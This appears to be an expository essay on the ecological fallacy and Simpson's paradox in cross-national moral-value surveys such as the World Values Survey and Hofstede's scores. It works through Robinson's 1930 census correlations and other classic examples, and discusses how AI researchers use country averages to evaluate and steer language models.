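# Ecological Fallacies in Cross-National Data on Moral Values for AI

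## How answers from individuals become country-level moral data

Cross-national data on moral values show what people in different countries think is right, wrong or excusable, such as whether abortion or cheating on taxes can be justified. Researchers collect answers from individuals, then for most purposes combine them into one figure per country. AI researchers also use these country figures, mainly to study language models. A constant risk in this work is the ecological fallacy, which is concluding, without further evidence, that a relation found among groups also holds among the individuals in them.

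*The Moral Machine experiment* (2018) reports an online study in which people around the world chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. In one country-level comparison, as summarised by the bioethics news site BioEdge, participants from countries with high economic inequality showed a larger gap between how they treated high-status and low-status characters, meaning that they favoured high-status characters more strongly.

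That sentence has three possible readings. It could be about individuals, meaning that someone who accepts large differences in income also tends to save the executive before the homeless man. It could be about countries, meaning that those with higher inequality tend to have a larger average gap. Or it could be about cultures, the shared ways of thinking that people learn from those around them and that need not stop at a border. The evidence consists of one inequality figure and one average gap per country, so it bears directly on the reading about countries, while the other two need further evidence or assumptions.

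### From one answer to a country average

Much of the data in this field comes from the World Values Survey (WVS), which the political scientist Ronald Inglehart and a team at the University of Michigan started in 1981. Over 450,000 people in 120 countries have since taken part, according to the Policy Institute at King's, which is running the next British round.

The seventh wave of the World Values Survey (WVS) targeted everyone aged 18 or over who had lived in a private household in the country for the past six months, whatever their nationality, citizenship or language. A WVS average for Germany is therefore an average over residents of Germany, including those who grew up elsewhere. National teams had to reach an effective sample of 1,200 people, or 1,000 in countries with fewer than two million inhabitants and 1,500 in very large or diverse ones such as India and China. An effective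 sample is the number of purely random interviews that would give the same precision. According to WVS Indonesia's account of the standards, a sample must cover at least 95% of the population, teams may leave out regions that hold less than 1–3% of it, and migrant workers count only after 24 months in the country. These rules can leave small regional minorities out of the national figure.

Most respondents answered an interviewer face to face, but the American team worked by web and telephone. People may well disclose things about sex or suicide on a web form that they would not tell an interviewer in person, so part of the difference between the American average and another country's could come from the survey method. The averages alone are not enough to determine how large that part is. Language may also affect the answers. Teams had to translate the questionnaire into every language spoken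 by at least 15% of the population, which leaves speakers of smaller languages to answer in a second one.

Most of the moral questions in the World Values Survey's wave 7 questionnaire are in one block. Interviewers read out 19 actions, and respondents rate each from 1 ("never justifiable") to 10 ("always justifiable"). Some concern honesty, such as dodging a fare or taking a bribe. Others concern sex and family life (homosexuality, divorce, casual sex), the ending of life (abortion, euthanasia, the death penalty), or violence, from parents beating children to terrorism.

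To get a country average, researchers add up the ratings and divide by the number of people who gave one. If $y_{ij}$ is the rating from person $i$ in country $j$, and $n_j$ people in that country answered, the average is

$$\bar{y}_j = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{i=1}^{n_j} y_{ij}$$

The American answers on homosexuality show how an average can differ from the answers most people gave. The International Household Survey Network (IHSN) catalogue entry for the *World Values Survey* (2024) lists ratings from 2,552 people, of whom 904 chose 10, 443 chose 1 and 430 chose 5. The mean is about 6.5, yet only 219 people chose 6 or 7. These are raw counts, whereas published averages are normally weighted to correct for groups that the sample over- or under-represents.

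A country average can also be a share, such as the 35% of those Americans who answered "always justifiable". In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) keep the share for every option, dividing the number of people who chose it by the number who chose any option. These shares preserve the split between the 1s and the 10s, which the mean loses. But because the shares for each question are listed separately, they don't show whether the same people accept both abortion and euthanasia.

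Other country figures combine many questions. The Inglehart–Welzel map, which charts countries by their values, uses ten WVS indicators, including trust, national pride, the importance of God and the acceptability of abortion. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that factor analysis (a method that condenses many related answers into a few scores) yields two scores, one running from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival to self-expression. A country's position is the weighted average of its respondents' scores.

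The data also age. Wave 7 ran from 2017 to 2022, and a last update in April 2024 added India and Uzbekistan. According to the European Values Study, the joint file of the two surveys covers more than 156,000 respondents from 92 countries and regions. Wave 8 began in January 2024. In a 2025 call for investigators, the World Values Survey planned to cover over 80 countries by 2026, but several teams were still looking for funding. AI papers from 2026 still use wave 7, so they compare new models with some answers that are nine years old.

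### Hofstede's national scores

The other common source is older. In the 1970s the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede had more than 100,000 questionnaires from employees of IBM subsidiaries in 40 countries. He first tried to analyse them across individuals. He writes in BBVA OpenMind's *The concept of culture* that, "after a long struggle", he found the data made much more sense when he compared mean answers across countries. The patterns among those means became "dimensions" of national culture. The current version has six, including individualism versus collectivism and power distance (how a society handles inequality between people), with scores from 0 to 100 for between 76 and 93 countries.

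On the Inglehart–Welzel map, each respondent has a score, and a country's position is the average of its respondents' scores. Hofstede instead averaged the answers within each country first and then looked for patterns among those averages, so his dimensions are patterns among countries. He warns that questions which correlate strongly across national means usually do not correlate across individuals, and may even correlate in the opposite direction.

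Studying one employer has the advantage of comparing people in broadly similar jobs, but it means the original scores describe IBM staff. *Frequently asked questions*, from The Culture Factor, the consultancy that publishes current scores, acknowledges this limitation when it explains why the United States dropped sharply on individualism after a 2017 revision. It says the first score may have been too high, partly because IBM's American sample was mostly white. Anyone can download the older scores from Hofstede's site, where the page *Dimension data matrix* also offers a file that moves outliers back inside the scale (Slovakia's power distance goes from 104 to 100). The same page repeats a favourite remark of Hofstede's, that "dimensions do not exist" and are products of the imagination that help people understand, but people who copy the scores into a spreadsheet tend to omit this caveat.

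### From averages to correlations

Once each country has a figure, a researcher can correlate it with any other national figure. A correlation is a number from −1 to +1 that measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. Ready-made files make this easy. The Quality of Government (QoG) project in Gothenburg, for example, merges survey answers into a large table of national statistics. Its column *Justifiable: cheating on taxes* covers 37 countries in the standard cross-section and 108 in the file that runs over time. A user can correlate that column with national income or corruption without looking at any individual's answers. Each country is one row, so a thousand Andorran respondents count as much as 2,500 American ones, and the correlation's sample size is the number of countries.

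In AI research, the second figure in a country-level comparison often comes from a model. *The Culture Within* (2026) tests, across all 903 pairs of 43 countries, whether countries that a language model represents alike internally also give similar answers in the World Values Survey. The correlations were .34 for Llama, .28 for Gemma and .52 for Qwen, three families of openly downloadable models. Geography alone does nearly as well as Llama and Gemma, with a correlation with the survey of .25 for the distance between two countries and .28 for whether they belong to different parts of the world. The paper limits its conclusion to agreement with this survey measure, not culture in general. That limit is right, and the calculation also includes no individual-level data.

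### Three uses in AI research

Researchers use country averages to measure whose values a model reflects. They give the model survey questions and look for the country whose answers come closest. Liu and colleagues did this with 144 WVS questions and 66 countries, using a score where 1 means the model's percentages match the country's exactly. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored .897 for the United States and .786 for Egypt, and was not especially close to China. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier evaluation in which five GPT models all fell near English-speaking and Protestant European countries on the Inglehart–Welzel map.

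Another use is steering, where the researcher tells the model which nationality to adopt. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) tests whether naming a country in the prompt moves GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 towards that country's WVS answers, using 101 questions and thirteen countries. Liu and colleagues ran a version that tells the model to pretend to be a member of the target country. For China, this raised GPT-5's score from .835 to .895 with English prompts. This procedure shifts from the individual to the country, because the prompt describes one member of a country and the score compares the output with the spread of answers from more than a thousand. The title of *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), a paper on the social determinants of model alignment across Europe, states the objection to this.

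Researchers also use country data to propose how machines ought to behave. *The Moral Machine experiment* offers its results as a contribution to "socially acceptable principles for machine ethics". *LKValues* (2026) aims to align models with the societal values of Sri Lanka. Liu and colleagues reason that no model can match every country at once, and hypothesise that the average human opinion is the ideal goal. No survey can show why the average opinion should bind anyone, so that goal needs a separate argument. The average also depends on how countries are weighted. If every country counts equally, Andorra affects the average as much as China does.

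### Two kinds of correlation, two fallacies

An individual correlation is a correlation across people. It is "pooled" when all countries go into one calculation and "within-country" when each country has its own. An ecological correlation is a correlation across groups, here using country averages. ("Ecological" here refers to areas or groups as units, not to nature.) In symbols, if person $i$ in country $j$ gives two answers $x_{ij}$ and $y_{ij}$, an individual correlation relates $x_{ij}$ to $y_{ij}$ across people, and an ecological correlation relates the averages $\bar{x}_j$ and $\bar{y}_j$ across countries.

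Ecological, pooled and within-group correlations can differ widely. *Bats, bugs, and babies* (2025), a critique of an epidemiological study that relied on county data, gives an invented example with 16 individuals in four groups. The paper reports the ecological and pooled correlations, and readers can calculate the within-group correlations from the data it prints.

| Correlation | What one data point is | Value |
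|---|---|---|
| Ecological | A group, with its two means | .998 |
| Individual, pooled | A person, all groups together | −.07 |
| Individual, within-group | A person, beside others in the same group | −.87 to −.98 |

Within every group, people who are high on one variable tend to be low on the other, but someone who saw only the four pairs of means would conclude the opposite.

The ecological fallacy is inferring either of the other rows from the first without further evidence. The conclusion may be correct, but the group data don't establish it. Hofstede's essay uses the term more broadly, for applying any characteristic of a society to the individuals in it. Describing a particular Swede by Sweden's average is also a mistake, but it concerns a level on one variable, while the narrower fallacy concerns a relation between two variables.

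Kurz (2019), in *Individuals are not small groups, II*, traces the idea of the ecological fallacy to a 1939 paper by the psychologist E. L. Thorndike, whose title refers to the fallacy of imputing group correlations to individuals. The sociologist William S. Robinson made the idea famous with a 1950 paper that used American census data to show that group and individual correlations can even have opposite signs. Robinson wrote of "ecological correlations" and often gets credit for the whole phrase, but "ecological fallacy" seems to appear first in 1958, in Hanan Selvin's paper on Durkheim's *Suicide*. Lawrence Hubert and Howard Wainer, quoted in the blog post *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics* (2011), give the same sequence and add that ecological correlations tend to be a lot higher than individual ones. Some language-model papers, such as *Addressing the Ecological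 Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context* (Soni, Kunjadiya and colleagues, 2026), instead use the term to mean treating texts by the same author as if they were independent.

Robinson's conclusion went further than his argument required. In the 1950 paper, he hoped to end the use of "meaningless correlations" between groups and send researchers back to the properties of individuals. That invites the reverse error, the individualistic fallacy, which is to infer a relation among groups from a relation among individuals. Suppose that in every country the richer residents are more accepting of divorce. Richer countries could still be less accepting on average, since law, religion or history could push whole countries the other way. Idrovo (2011), in *Three Criteria for Ecological Fallacy*, reports the view that recognising this error matters as much as recognising the ecological one. *The individualistic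 fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* criticises the belief that associations among individuals are intrinsically more truthful. That criticism seems right for questions about countries themselves, such as whether more unequal countries show a larger average gap between the executive and the homeless man. Country averages are the right kind of data for that question.

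## Why correlations between countries differ from correlations between people

Researchers often use group figures to answer questions about individuals. Robinson's 1950 paper, *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, lists more than a dozen studies that did this with figures for American areas, on subjects from the 1932 presidential vote in Chicago to birth rates. Robinson believed the researchers wanted to learn about individuals and used area percentages only because they had no individual data. He tested how well the percentages work as a substitute, using a census that had both kinds of data.

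### The 1930 census

Robinson's figures cover about 97 million Black and white Americans aged ten or over. Roughly 16% of the Black population was illiterate, compared with less than 3% of the white population. Across individuals, the correlation between being Black and being illiterate, each scored 1 or 0, is .203. It is low despite the large gap because most people in both groups could read.

Robinson calculated the ecological correlation from only two percentages per area, the share of residents who were Black and the share who were illiterate. He did this first for the 48 states and then for the Census Bureau's nine divisions, which are groups of states such as New England. He also repeated the whole analysis with foreign birth in place of race.

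| What one data point is | Race and illiteracy | Foreign birth and illiteracy |
|---|---|---|
| A person | .203 | .118 |
| A state | .773 | −.526 |
| A division | .946 | −.619 |

The race correlation is nearly four times as large across states as across persons, and larger again across divisions. The foreign-birth correlation is more troubling because its sign changes. Immigrants were about three times as likely to be illiterate as people born in the United States (9.9% against 3.1%), yet areas with more immigrants had less illiteracy. Immigrants tended to settle where the native-born population was more literate, and their own higher illiteracy rate was not enough to cancel that advantage. Someone with only the state percentages might well have concluded that immigrants were more literate than native-born people.

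In 2011 Manfred te Grotenhuis, Rob Eisinga and S. V. Subramanian found that Robinson had used the wrong state-level data, and that the state correlation for foreign birth should be −.46, not −.53. Starmans (2018), in *Expeditie Robinson*, a Dutch essay on the paper's place in the history of statistics, calls the errors small and thinks Robinson's warning still holds. That seems right, since the corrected state correlation is still negative, while the correlation between individuals is positive (.118).

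The ecological and individual correlations can differ so much because they use different parts of the same table. The Middle Atlantic division had 21.5 million residents, of whom 868,000 were Black and 751,000 were illiterate. The ecological correlation uses only the two percentages calculated from these totals. The individual correlation also depends on how many people were both Black and illiterate, which can't be calculated from the totals. That number was 32,000, so 3.7% of the division's Black residents were illiterate, against 3.5% of its white residents, and the correlation within the division was almost zero. If the number had been 5,000 or 300,000, with the same totals, the ecological correlation would have been the same.

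Such reversals also occur in cross-national data. *Mind the level*, a critique of two psychology papers that relied on national data, cites a correlation of −.50 between religiosity and life satisfaction across nations, whereas meta-analyses of individuals find that more religious people tend to be more satisfied. In the same national data, suicide was slightly more common in richer countries (a correlation of .28), although low socioeconomic status is a risk factor for suicide among individuals.

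### Splitting the pooled correlation in two

The exact relation between the levels takes only a little algebra. As before, person $i$ in country $j$ gives two answers, $x_{ij}$ and $y_{ij}$. The distance between a person's answer and the overall mean $\bar{x}$ is the sum of two smaller distances, from the overall mean to the country average and from the country average to the person:

$$x_{ij}-\bar{x} = (\bar{x}_j-\bar{x}) + (x_{ij}-\bar{x}_j)$$

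Write the same thing for $y$, multiply the two expressions together and average the product over everyone. The result is the covariance, which measures how two answers vary together before any adjustment for how spread out they are. Multiplying out gives four terms. Two of them pair a country distance with a personal distance, and both are zero, because the personal distances within any one country add up to zero. What remains is

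$$\text{Cov}(x,y) = \text{Cov}_{\text{between}} + \text{Cov}_{\text{within}}$$

A correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations. Let $\eta_X^2$ be the between-country share of $x$, the fraction of all its variance that lies between country averages. The standard deviation of the country averages is then $\eta_X$ times that of the individual answers, and the standard deviation of the personal distances is $\sqrt{1-\eta_X^2}$ times it. Dividing through gives

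$$r = \eta_X\,\eta_Y\,r_e + \sqrt{(1-\eta_X^2)(1-\eta_Y^2)}\;r_w$$

where $r$ is the pooled individual correlation, $r_e$ the ecological correlation and $r_w$ the within-country individual correlation.

Robinson printed the same equation with the ecological correlation on the left:

$$r_e = \frac{1}{\eta_X\eta_Y}\,r \;-\; \frac{\sqrt{1-\eta_X^2}\sqrt{1-\eta_Y^2}}{\eta_X\eta_Y}\,r_w$$

Multiply both sides by $\eta_X\eta_Y$, move the last term across, and the two versions match.

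The equation requires an $r_w$ calculated by pooling everyone's distances from their own country's average. Robinson describes $r_w$ as a population-weighted average of the separate within-area correlations, which is not quite the same when answers are more spread out in some areas than in others. The equation also requires an ecological correlation that weights each area by its population. In the census, this weighting made almost no difference (.946 with weights, .944 without). Analysts of value surveys usually count each country once, and the equation stays exact if they also weight respondents so that every country counts equally in the other terms.

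Suppose now that two moral questions each have a between-country share of .10. (The figure is invented, and real shares differ from question to question.) The ecological correlation is .80 and the within-country correlation is −.05. Since $\eta_X\eta_Y = \sqrt{.10}\times\sqrt{.10} = .10$, and the other weight is .90 by the same reasoning,

$$r = (.10)(.80) + (.90)(-.05) = .080 - .045 = .035$$

A scatterplot of the countries would show a strong positive correlation. Among people in the same country, the correlation is slightly negative, and when everyone is pooled, it is close to zero.

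The pooled correlation depends heavily on the between-country shares. If both shares were .50, the same two correlations would give a pooled correlation of .375. When both are .10, even a perfect ecological correlation adds only .10 to the pooled correlation, and the rest comes from the correlation within countries. An analyst who knew only these shares and the ecological correlation of .80 could conclude only that the pooled correlation lies between −.82 and .98.

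### Why averaging tends to enlarge correlations

Averaging alone does not produce the large ecological correlations. In *Ecological Inference*, Siegel considers the case where people are assigned at random to groups of $n$. Averaging within groups reduces the variance of each answer to $1/n$ of its value among individuals. It reduces the covariance between answers by the same factor, so the correlation stays the same, apart from sampling error.

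Countries are not random groups, because people in the same country share laws, schools and a history that can push many of their answers the same way. When a researcher averages the answers within each country, personal differences mostly cancel out and the effects of these shared influences remain.

In the invented example, suppose each answer has a total variance of 1, of which .10 comes from the country and .90 from personal differences. Averaging over 1,000 people cancels most of the personal part, which shrinks to .0009, while the country part stays at .10. Over 99% of the variation among the averages therefore comes from countries. The within-country covariance between the two answers shrinks by the same factor, from −.045 to −.000045, while the between-country covariance is .08. The averages therefore contain almost no information about how the two answers are related among people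 in the same country.

Subramanian, Jones and colleagues reanalysed Robinson's census data with a multilevel model in *Revisiting Robinson* (2009) and found that one shared cause was the Jim Crow laws that segregated schools in some states.

Averaging over far fewer than 1,000 people can have a similar effect. In *Relationships Between Group Averages and Individual Observations*, Abel and Waugh (1966) report correlations between the total living expenses of American farm families in 1955 and several other items. They calculated the correlations first across 3,985 families, then across the averages of the 97 counties where those families lived, with about 41 families per county.

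| Correlation of total living expenses with | Across families | Across counties |
|---|---|---|
| Value of farm products | .33 | .73 |
| Spending on education | .43 | .50 |
| Spending on medical care | .56 | .79 |
| Spending on recreation | .14 | .82 |
| Spending on reading | −.11 | .82 |

All five correlations are higher between counties than between families, but by very different amounts. The correlation for education barely changes, while the one for reading goes from slightly negative to strongly positive. Reading probably changes so much because a family's spending on books and newspapers depends mostly on its own tastes, which average out across a county, while the county's general prosperity does not. Because the increases differ, researchers can't use a fixed factor to convert a county correlation back into a family one.

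The result also depends on how the researcher forms the groups. Abel and Waugh correlated monthly income with the value of the food eaten in a week among 80 low-income families on public assistance in a large eastern city. They then grouped the same families in several ways and weighted each group by its size. The paper reports squared correlations, and the correlations below are their square roots.

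| Grouping of the 80 families | Correlation of income with food |
|---|---|
| None | .49 |
| By income | .87 |
| By food consumption | .88 |
| By both at once (16 cells) | .55 |
| By family size | .98 |

Their explanation starts from the slope, the amount by which food rises for each extra dollar of income. If $b$ is that slope and $s_X$ and $s_Y$ are the standard deviations of income and food, then

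$$r = b\,\frac{s_X}{s_Y}$$

Across individual families, an extra dollar of monthly income went with about 10.5 cents more spent on food a week. Grouping families by income leaves that slope unchanged. It also keeps most of the spread in income, because the groups differ in income by design. But it removes much of the spread in food spending, because it averages together families with the same income who spend very different amounts on food. The ratio $s_X/s_Y$ therefore rises, and the correlation rises with it. Grouping by food spending has the same effect with the two variables swapped. Grouping by both shrinks the two spreads about equally, which is why .55 is so close to .49.

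Of these groupings, family size is the closest to country. It is a third variable related to both income and food, since larger families received larger relief payments and ate more. Grouping by family size changes the slope as well as the correlation, raising the slope from 10.5 cents to 15. Country is likewise a third variable that can affect both of the answers a researcher wants to correlate, so there is no reason to expect either the correlation or the slope to stay the same after grouping.

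Abel and Waugh call it "a reprehensible practice" to leave group averages unweighted, since a group of five families then counts as much as one of 21. Most country-level studies of values give every country equal weight in this way. The criticism is fair when the averages are used to draw conclusions about individuals. If the question is about countries, counting each country once is defensible, and Abel and Waugh say that the appropriate correlation depends on the purpose of the study.

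### Larger units

In both of Robinson's examples, the correlation is stronger across nine divisions than across 48 states. Gehlke and Biehl had already noted in 1934 that correlations between census areas grew with the areas' average size.

Robinson uses his equation to explain why the ecological correlation usually grows when areas are merged into larger ones, such as states into divisions. The larger areas are more mixed inside, which raises the within-area correlation and reduces the share of each variable's variation that lies between areas. The first change by itself would lower the ecological correlation, while the second raises it. According to Robinson, the second has considerably more influence.

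Local conditions may give one state more illiteracy than its racial make-up would suggest, and its neighbour less. Merging the two states cancels out these local differences, just as averaging over people cancels out their individual differences. The broad regional differences remain, and if they affect both variables, the points on the scatterplot move closer to a line.

Correlations between areas depend on where the boundaries run. Across Iowa's 99 counties, the Republican vote in 1968 and the share of residents over 65 had a correlation of .35. In the 1970s the geographer Stan Openshaw merged these counties into larger zones in thousands of different ways, and the correlation varied substantially, even when the number of zones stayed the same. Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem.

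Countries vary greatly in size, and their borders were not drawn to suit a study of values. Some researchers merge countries into cultural zones, such as "Protestant Europe" on the Inglehart–Welzel map. A correlation across eight or nine such zones may well be larger than the correlation across the countries in them, even though the survey answers are the same. The larger correlation is not evidence that zones capture culture better than countries do.

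### A premise that Robinson's own data contradict

Robinson went beyond saying that the two correlations differ. He argued that the ecological one will normally be the larger. From his equation he derived that this happens, for a positive pooled correlation, whenever

$$r_w < k\,r, \qquad k = \frac{1-\eta_X\eta_Y}{\sqrt{1-\eta_X^2}\sqrt{1-\eta_Y^2}}$$

The number $k$ is at least 1, because $(1-\eta_X\eta_Y)^2 - (1-\eta_X^2)(1-\eta_Y^2) = (\eta_X-\eta_Y)^2 \geq 0$. So if the within-area correlation is no larger than the pooled one, the ecological correlation is at least as large as the pooled one, and usually larger.

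That "if" is an empirical premise. Robinson wrote that, according to all available evidence, the correlation is "certainly not larger" within relatively homogeneous groups than in the population at large. This is somewhat plausible, because people in one area tend to resemble each other, and a narrower range of answers often weakens a correlation. Siegel also accepts the premise, except for "contrived examples".

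The foreign-birth figures, which nobody contrived, contradict it. Solve the decomposition for the within-area correlation and put in the values for the nine divisions:

$$r_w = \frac{.118 + .619\,\eta_X\eta_Y}{\sqrt{(1-\eta_X^2)(1-\eta_Y^2)}}$$

The numerator is greater than .118 and the denominator is less than 1, so the within-division correlation must be above .118, whatever the between-area shares are. The same is true for states, whether we use Robinson's −.526 or the corrected −.46. Foreign birth was more strongly correlated with illiteracy within areas than in the country as a whole, because pooling the areas added the opposite pattern between them, which weakened the overall correlation. *Bats, bugs, and babies* gives a more extreme example of this effect, using 16 invented individuals.

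Robinson's main conclusion does not need the premise. The two correlations are equal only if $r_w$ equals $k$ times $r$, and there is rarely a reason to expect that. But without the premise, the error does not always go in one direction, so a researcher cannot assume that an ecological correlation is an exaggerated version of the individual one and simply shrink it. For foreign birth, the ecological correlation is −.619 and the individual one is .118, so shrinking the first would not even give the right sign.

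The failure also matters for anyone who has individual answers from many countries. If the answers are pooled across countries and the correlation between two values is near zero, the values may be unrelated, or they may be related within countries while differences between countries offset that relationship. The only way to distinguish these cases is to calculate the correlations within and between countries separately.

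### When the two levels agree

Random groups are one case of agreement. Another is easiest to see when both answers have the same between-country share, $\eta^2$. The decomposition then becomes

$$r = \eta^2\,r_e + (1-\eta^2)\,r_w$$

and the pooled correlation is simply a weighted average of the other two. It equals the ecological correlation only if the within-country correlation has that value as well. (There is also the trivial case where everyone in a country gives the same answer, and the share is 1.) When the shares differ, agreement requires a within-country correlation somewhat stronger than the pooled one, by the factor $k$.

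Slopes agree under a different condition, which is easier to interpret. Suppose a person's answer $y$ depends on their own $x$ and also on the average $x$ of the country they live in:

$$y_{ij} = \alpha + \beta x_{ij} + \gamma\bar{x}_j + \text{error}$$

Here $\beta$ is the slope among people in the same country, and $\gamma$ is the contextual effect, the difference that living in a country with a high average makes for people with the same individual score. If $x$ is religiosity and $y$ is disapproval of divorce, $\gamma$ is about whether equally religious people disapprove more when their compatriots are devout. Averaging both sides over each country gives

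$$\bar{y}_j = \alpha + (\beta+\gamma)\,\bar{x}_j + \text{error}$$

According to Lancaster University's *Methods for Spatially Aggregated Data*, a regression on group averages therefore estimates $\beta+\gamma$, not $\beta$. The country slope matches the individual slope if $\gamma$ is zero and no other cause that differs between countries is correlated with their average $x$. If $\beta$ is positive and $\gamma$ is negative and larger in magnitude, the country slope is negative even though the individual slope is positive. Country averages give only the sum, so they cannot show whether $\gamma$ is zero.

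Correlations between countries usually differ from correlations between people even when the slopes are the same. Suppose two answers, $x$ and $y$, each have a variance of 1, with a slope of .30 among individuals and no contextual effect, so that the pooled correlation is also .30. Suppose also that the between-country share of $x$ is .10 and that everything else that affects $y$ is purely personal. A researcher who averages 1,000 people per country will find the same slope of .30 across countries, apart from sampling error. But averaging nearly cancels out those personal influences on $y$, so the correlation across countries is about .95.

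## Simpson's paradox in cross-national value data

A researcher who has individual answers from every country doesn't have to guess about people from country averages, but must still choose whether to pool the answers or analyze each country separately. The pooled answers can show one relation even when the answers within each country show the opposite. This is Simpson's paradox, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) defines as an association that emerges, disappears or reverses when a population is divided into subpopulations. It is named after the statistician Edward Simpson, who wrote about it in 1951, although Karl Pearson described a similar effect in 1899 and Udny Yule in 1903.

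Simpson's paradox is easy to confuse with the ecological fallacy, which is the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from country averages. Simpson's paradox is a pattern in the data and doesn't require averages. It involves two relations among individuals, one calculated by comparing each person with everyone in the sample and the other by comparing each person only with people from the same country.

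Robinson's figures on foreign birth show that an ecological correlation can mislead even without Simpson's paradox. The correlation among individuals was positive both within areas and when pooled, and only the correlation across areas was negative. When pooling does reverse the sign found within countries, the correlation between country averages must have the same sign as the pooled correlation, because the pooled covariance is the sum of a between-country part and a within-country part. Someone who inferred the pooled relation from country averages would then get its sign right, but could still be wrong about the relation within every country.

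### A survey of two countries

Suppose that a survey team asks 1,000 people in each of two countries whether they accept some practice, and whether they are religious. (All the numbers are invented.)

| | Religious people who accept | Non-religious people who accept | Everyone who accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 240 of 800 (30%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 280 of 1,000 (28%) |
| Country B | 140 of 200 (70%) | 480 of 800 (60%) | 620 of 1,000 (62%) |
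| Both countries | 380 of 1,000 (38%) | 520 of 1,000 (52%) | 900 of 2,000 (45%) |

In each country, religious people are 10 points more accepting than non-religious people. In the bottom row, which pools the countries, they are 14 points less accepting. Country A, where 80% of people are religious, is 34 points less accepting overall than country B, where 20% are.

The pooled figures are weighted averages, and the weights are what cause the reversal. Of the religious respondents, 80% live in country A, so their average is mostly A's 30%. Of the non-religious respondents, 80% live in country B, so their average is mostly B's 60%:

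$$0.8\times 30 + 0.2\times 70 = 38 \qquad\qquad 0.2\times 20 + 0.8\times 60 = 52$$

People in country A are 40 points less accepting than people in B with the same religious status. The pooled difference is therefore the 10 points from religion minus a share of those 40 points, and the share depends on how unevenly religious and non-religious people are spread over the two countries:

$$10 - 40\times(0.8-0.2) = -14$$

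If half of each country were religious, the last term would be zero and the pooled figures would be 50% and 40%, the same 10-point difference as in each country. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a reversal can't happen unless the grouping variable is associated with both of the others. A reversal is also impossible, whatever the mix of populations, if the lowest acceptance among religious people in any country is higher than the highest acceptance among non-religious people in any country. Here, acceptance is lower among religious people in A (30%) than among non-religious people in B (60%), so a reversal is possible.

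The pooled figure also depends on how much each country counts towards it. Suppose country A has ten times B's population and the researcher weights the answers accordingly. Acceptance is then 31.0% among religious people and 31.4% among non-religious people. The 14-point difference has almost disappeared, although the difference within each country is still 10 points. The World Values Survey interviews broadly similar numbers of people in large and small countries, so an unweighted pooled correlation from its data partly reflects the survey's design.

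Reversals of this kind occur in real regional data. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) retells a case that the demographer Nathan Keyfitz found in Canadian figures from 1971 to 1976. French-speaking families had more children on average than English-speaking families, both in Quebec (1.80 against 1.64) and in the other provinces (2.14 against 1.97). For Canada as a whole, English-speaking families had more (1.95 against 1.85). The reversal arose because families of both languages were smaller in Quebec, where 85.3% of French-speaking families lived but only 6.1% of English-speaking ones.

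It is hard to say how common such reversals are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations in which at most about 3% of randomly generated tables showed one. The rate is probably higher in value surveys, because a reversal needs groups that differ on both variables, and countries differ greatly in both religiosity and acceptance of things like divorce.

### Which figure to use

The computer scientist Judea Pearl argues in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (2013) that data alone can never settle whether to use the separate figures for each group, such as each country, or the combined figure. He credits the statisticians Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick with showing in 1981 that the separate figures can be right in one setting and the combined figure in another, even when the numbers are the same. In their medical example, the groups are men and women. A treatment doesn't change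 anyone's sex, so doctors should look at each sex separately. In their farming example, the groups are tall and short plants, and the variety a farmer chooses affects how tall the plants grow. Comparing only plants of equal height would ignore part of the variety's effect, so the combined figure is right.

Pearl turns this into a rule, the back-door criterion, for estimating the effect of one variable on another. A third variable is the right one to group by if it is not a consequence of the cause under study and it blocks every non-causal path between cause and effect that begins with an arrow pointing into the cause.

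In the invented survey, the cause under study is religion, the effect is acceptance, and the third variable is country. For most people, the country where they grew up affects both whether they are religious, through family and school, and what they accept, through law and custom. Country is then a confounder, a common cause of both answers. If nothing else confounds the comparison, the within-country figure is the right one, and religion makes people 10 points more accepting. Age could easily be another confounder, if older people are both more religious and less accepting. Pearl's "sure-thing" theorem explains why the pooled figure seems absurd here. An action that makes an outcome more likely in every group must also make it more likely overall, as long as the action does not change the relative sizes of the groups.

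That proviso can fail. Suppose religious people tend to move to country A because of their religion, as millions of people crossed the new borders when India was partitioned in 1947, and then adopt the views of those around them. The table would be the same, but country would now be part of the path from religion to acceptance. Comparing people within each country would leave out the part of religion's effect that works through migration, while the pooled difference of −14 would give the total effect, again if nothing else interferes.

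In real countries, most people probably live where they were born, and some moved for reasons connected to their values. Pearl notes that in certain models neither the combined nor the separate figures are correct, and that adding variables can reverse the sign again. In one of his examples, students who smoke get higher grades than nonsmokers overall, lower grades than nonsmokers of the same age, and higher grades than nonsmokers of the same age whose parents have similar incomes. So controlling for country can give the wrong answer, although I expect it to be right more often than not for questions about how religion affects people.

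Many questions about values are not causal. If we know only that a person from this sample is religious, the best estimate of the chance that they accept the practice is 38%. If we also know that the person lives in country B, the estimate should rise to 70%. The more religious country is less accepting by 34 points, and neither the 10 nor the 14 affects that comparison.

### The gender-equality paradox

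The same problem can arise when countries are grouped into regions of the world, just as it can when people are grouped into countries. The best-known dispute of this kind concerns differences between women and men. Since 2001, a number of studies have reported that these differences are larger in countries with more gender equality. Many people find this surprising, and researchers call it the gender-equality paradox. Much like country-level research on moral values, these studies reduce each country to one figure, in this case the gap between its women and its men, and correlate it with a national index.

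Gijsbert Stoet and David Geary made the idea famous in 2018 with a study of degrees in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). According to *Mind the gender gap*, which criticizes the study, it covered 67 countries and found that women were most under-represented where the Global Gender Gap Index showed the most equality, as in Finland, Norway and Sweden. Also in 2018, Armin Falk and Johannes Hermle studied preferences closer to moral values, such as altruism, along with patience and risk-taking. *Is modernization widening cultural differences?* reports that they surveyed representative samples totalling 80,000 people in 76 countries, and that the gender differences correlated at .67 with national income per person. The differences were among the largest in Canada and Sweden and among the smallest in Pakistan and Ghana.

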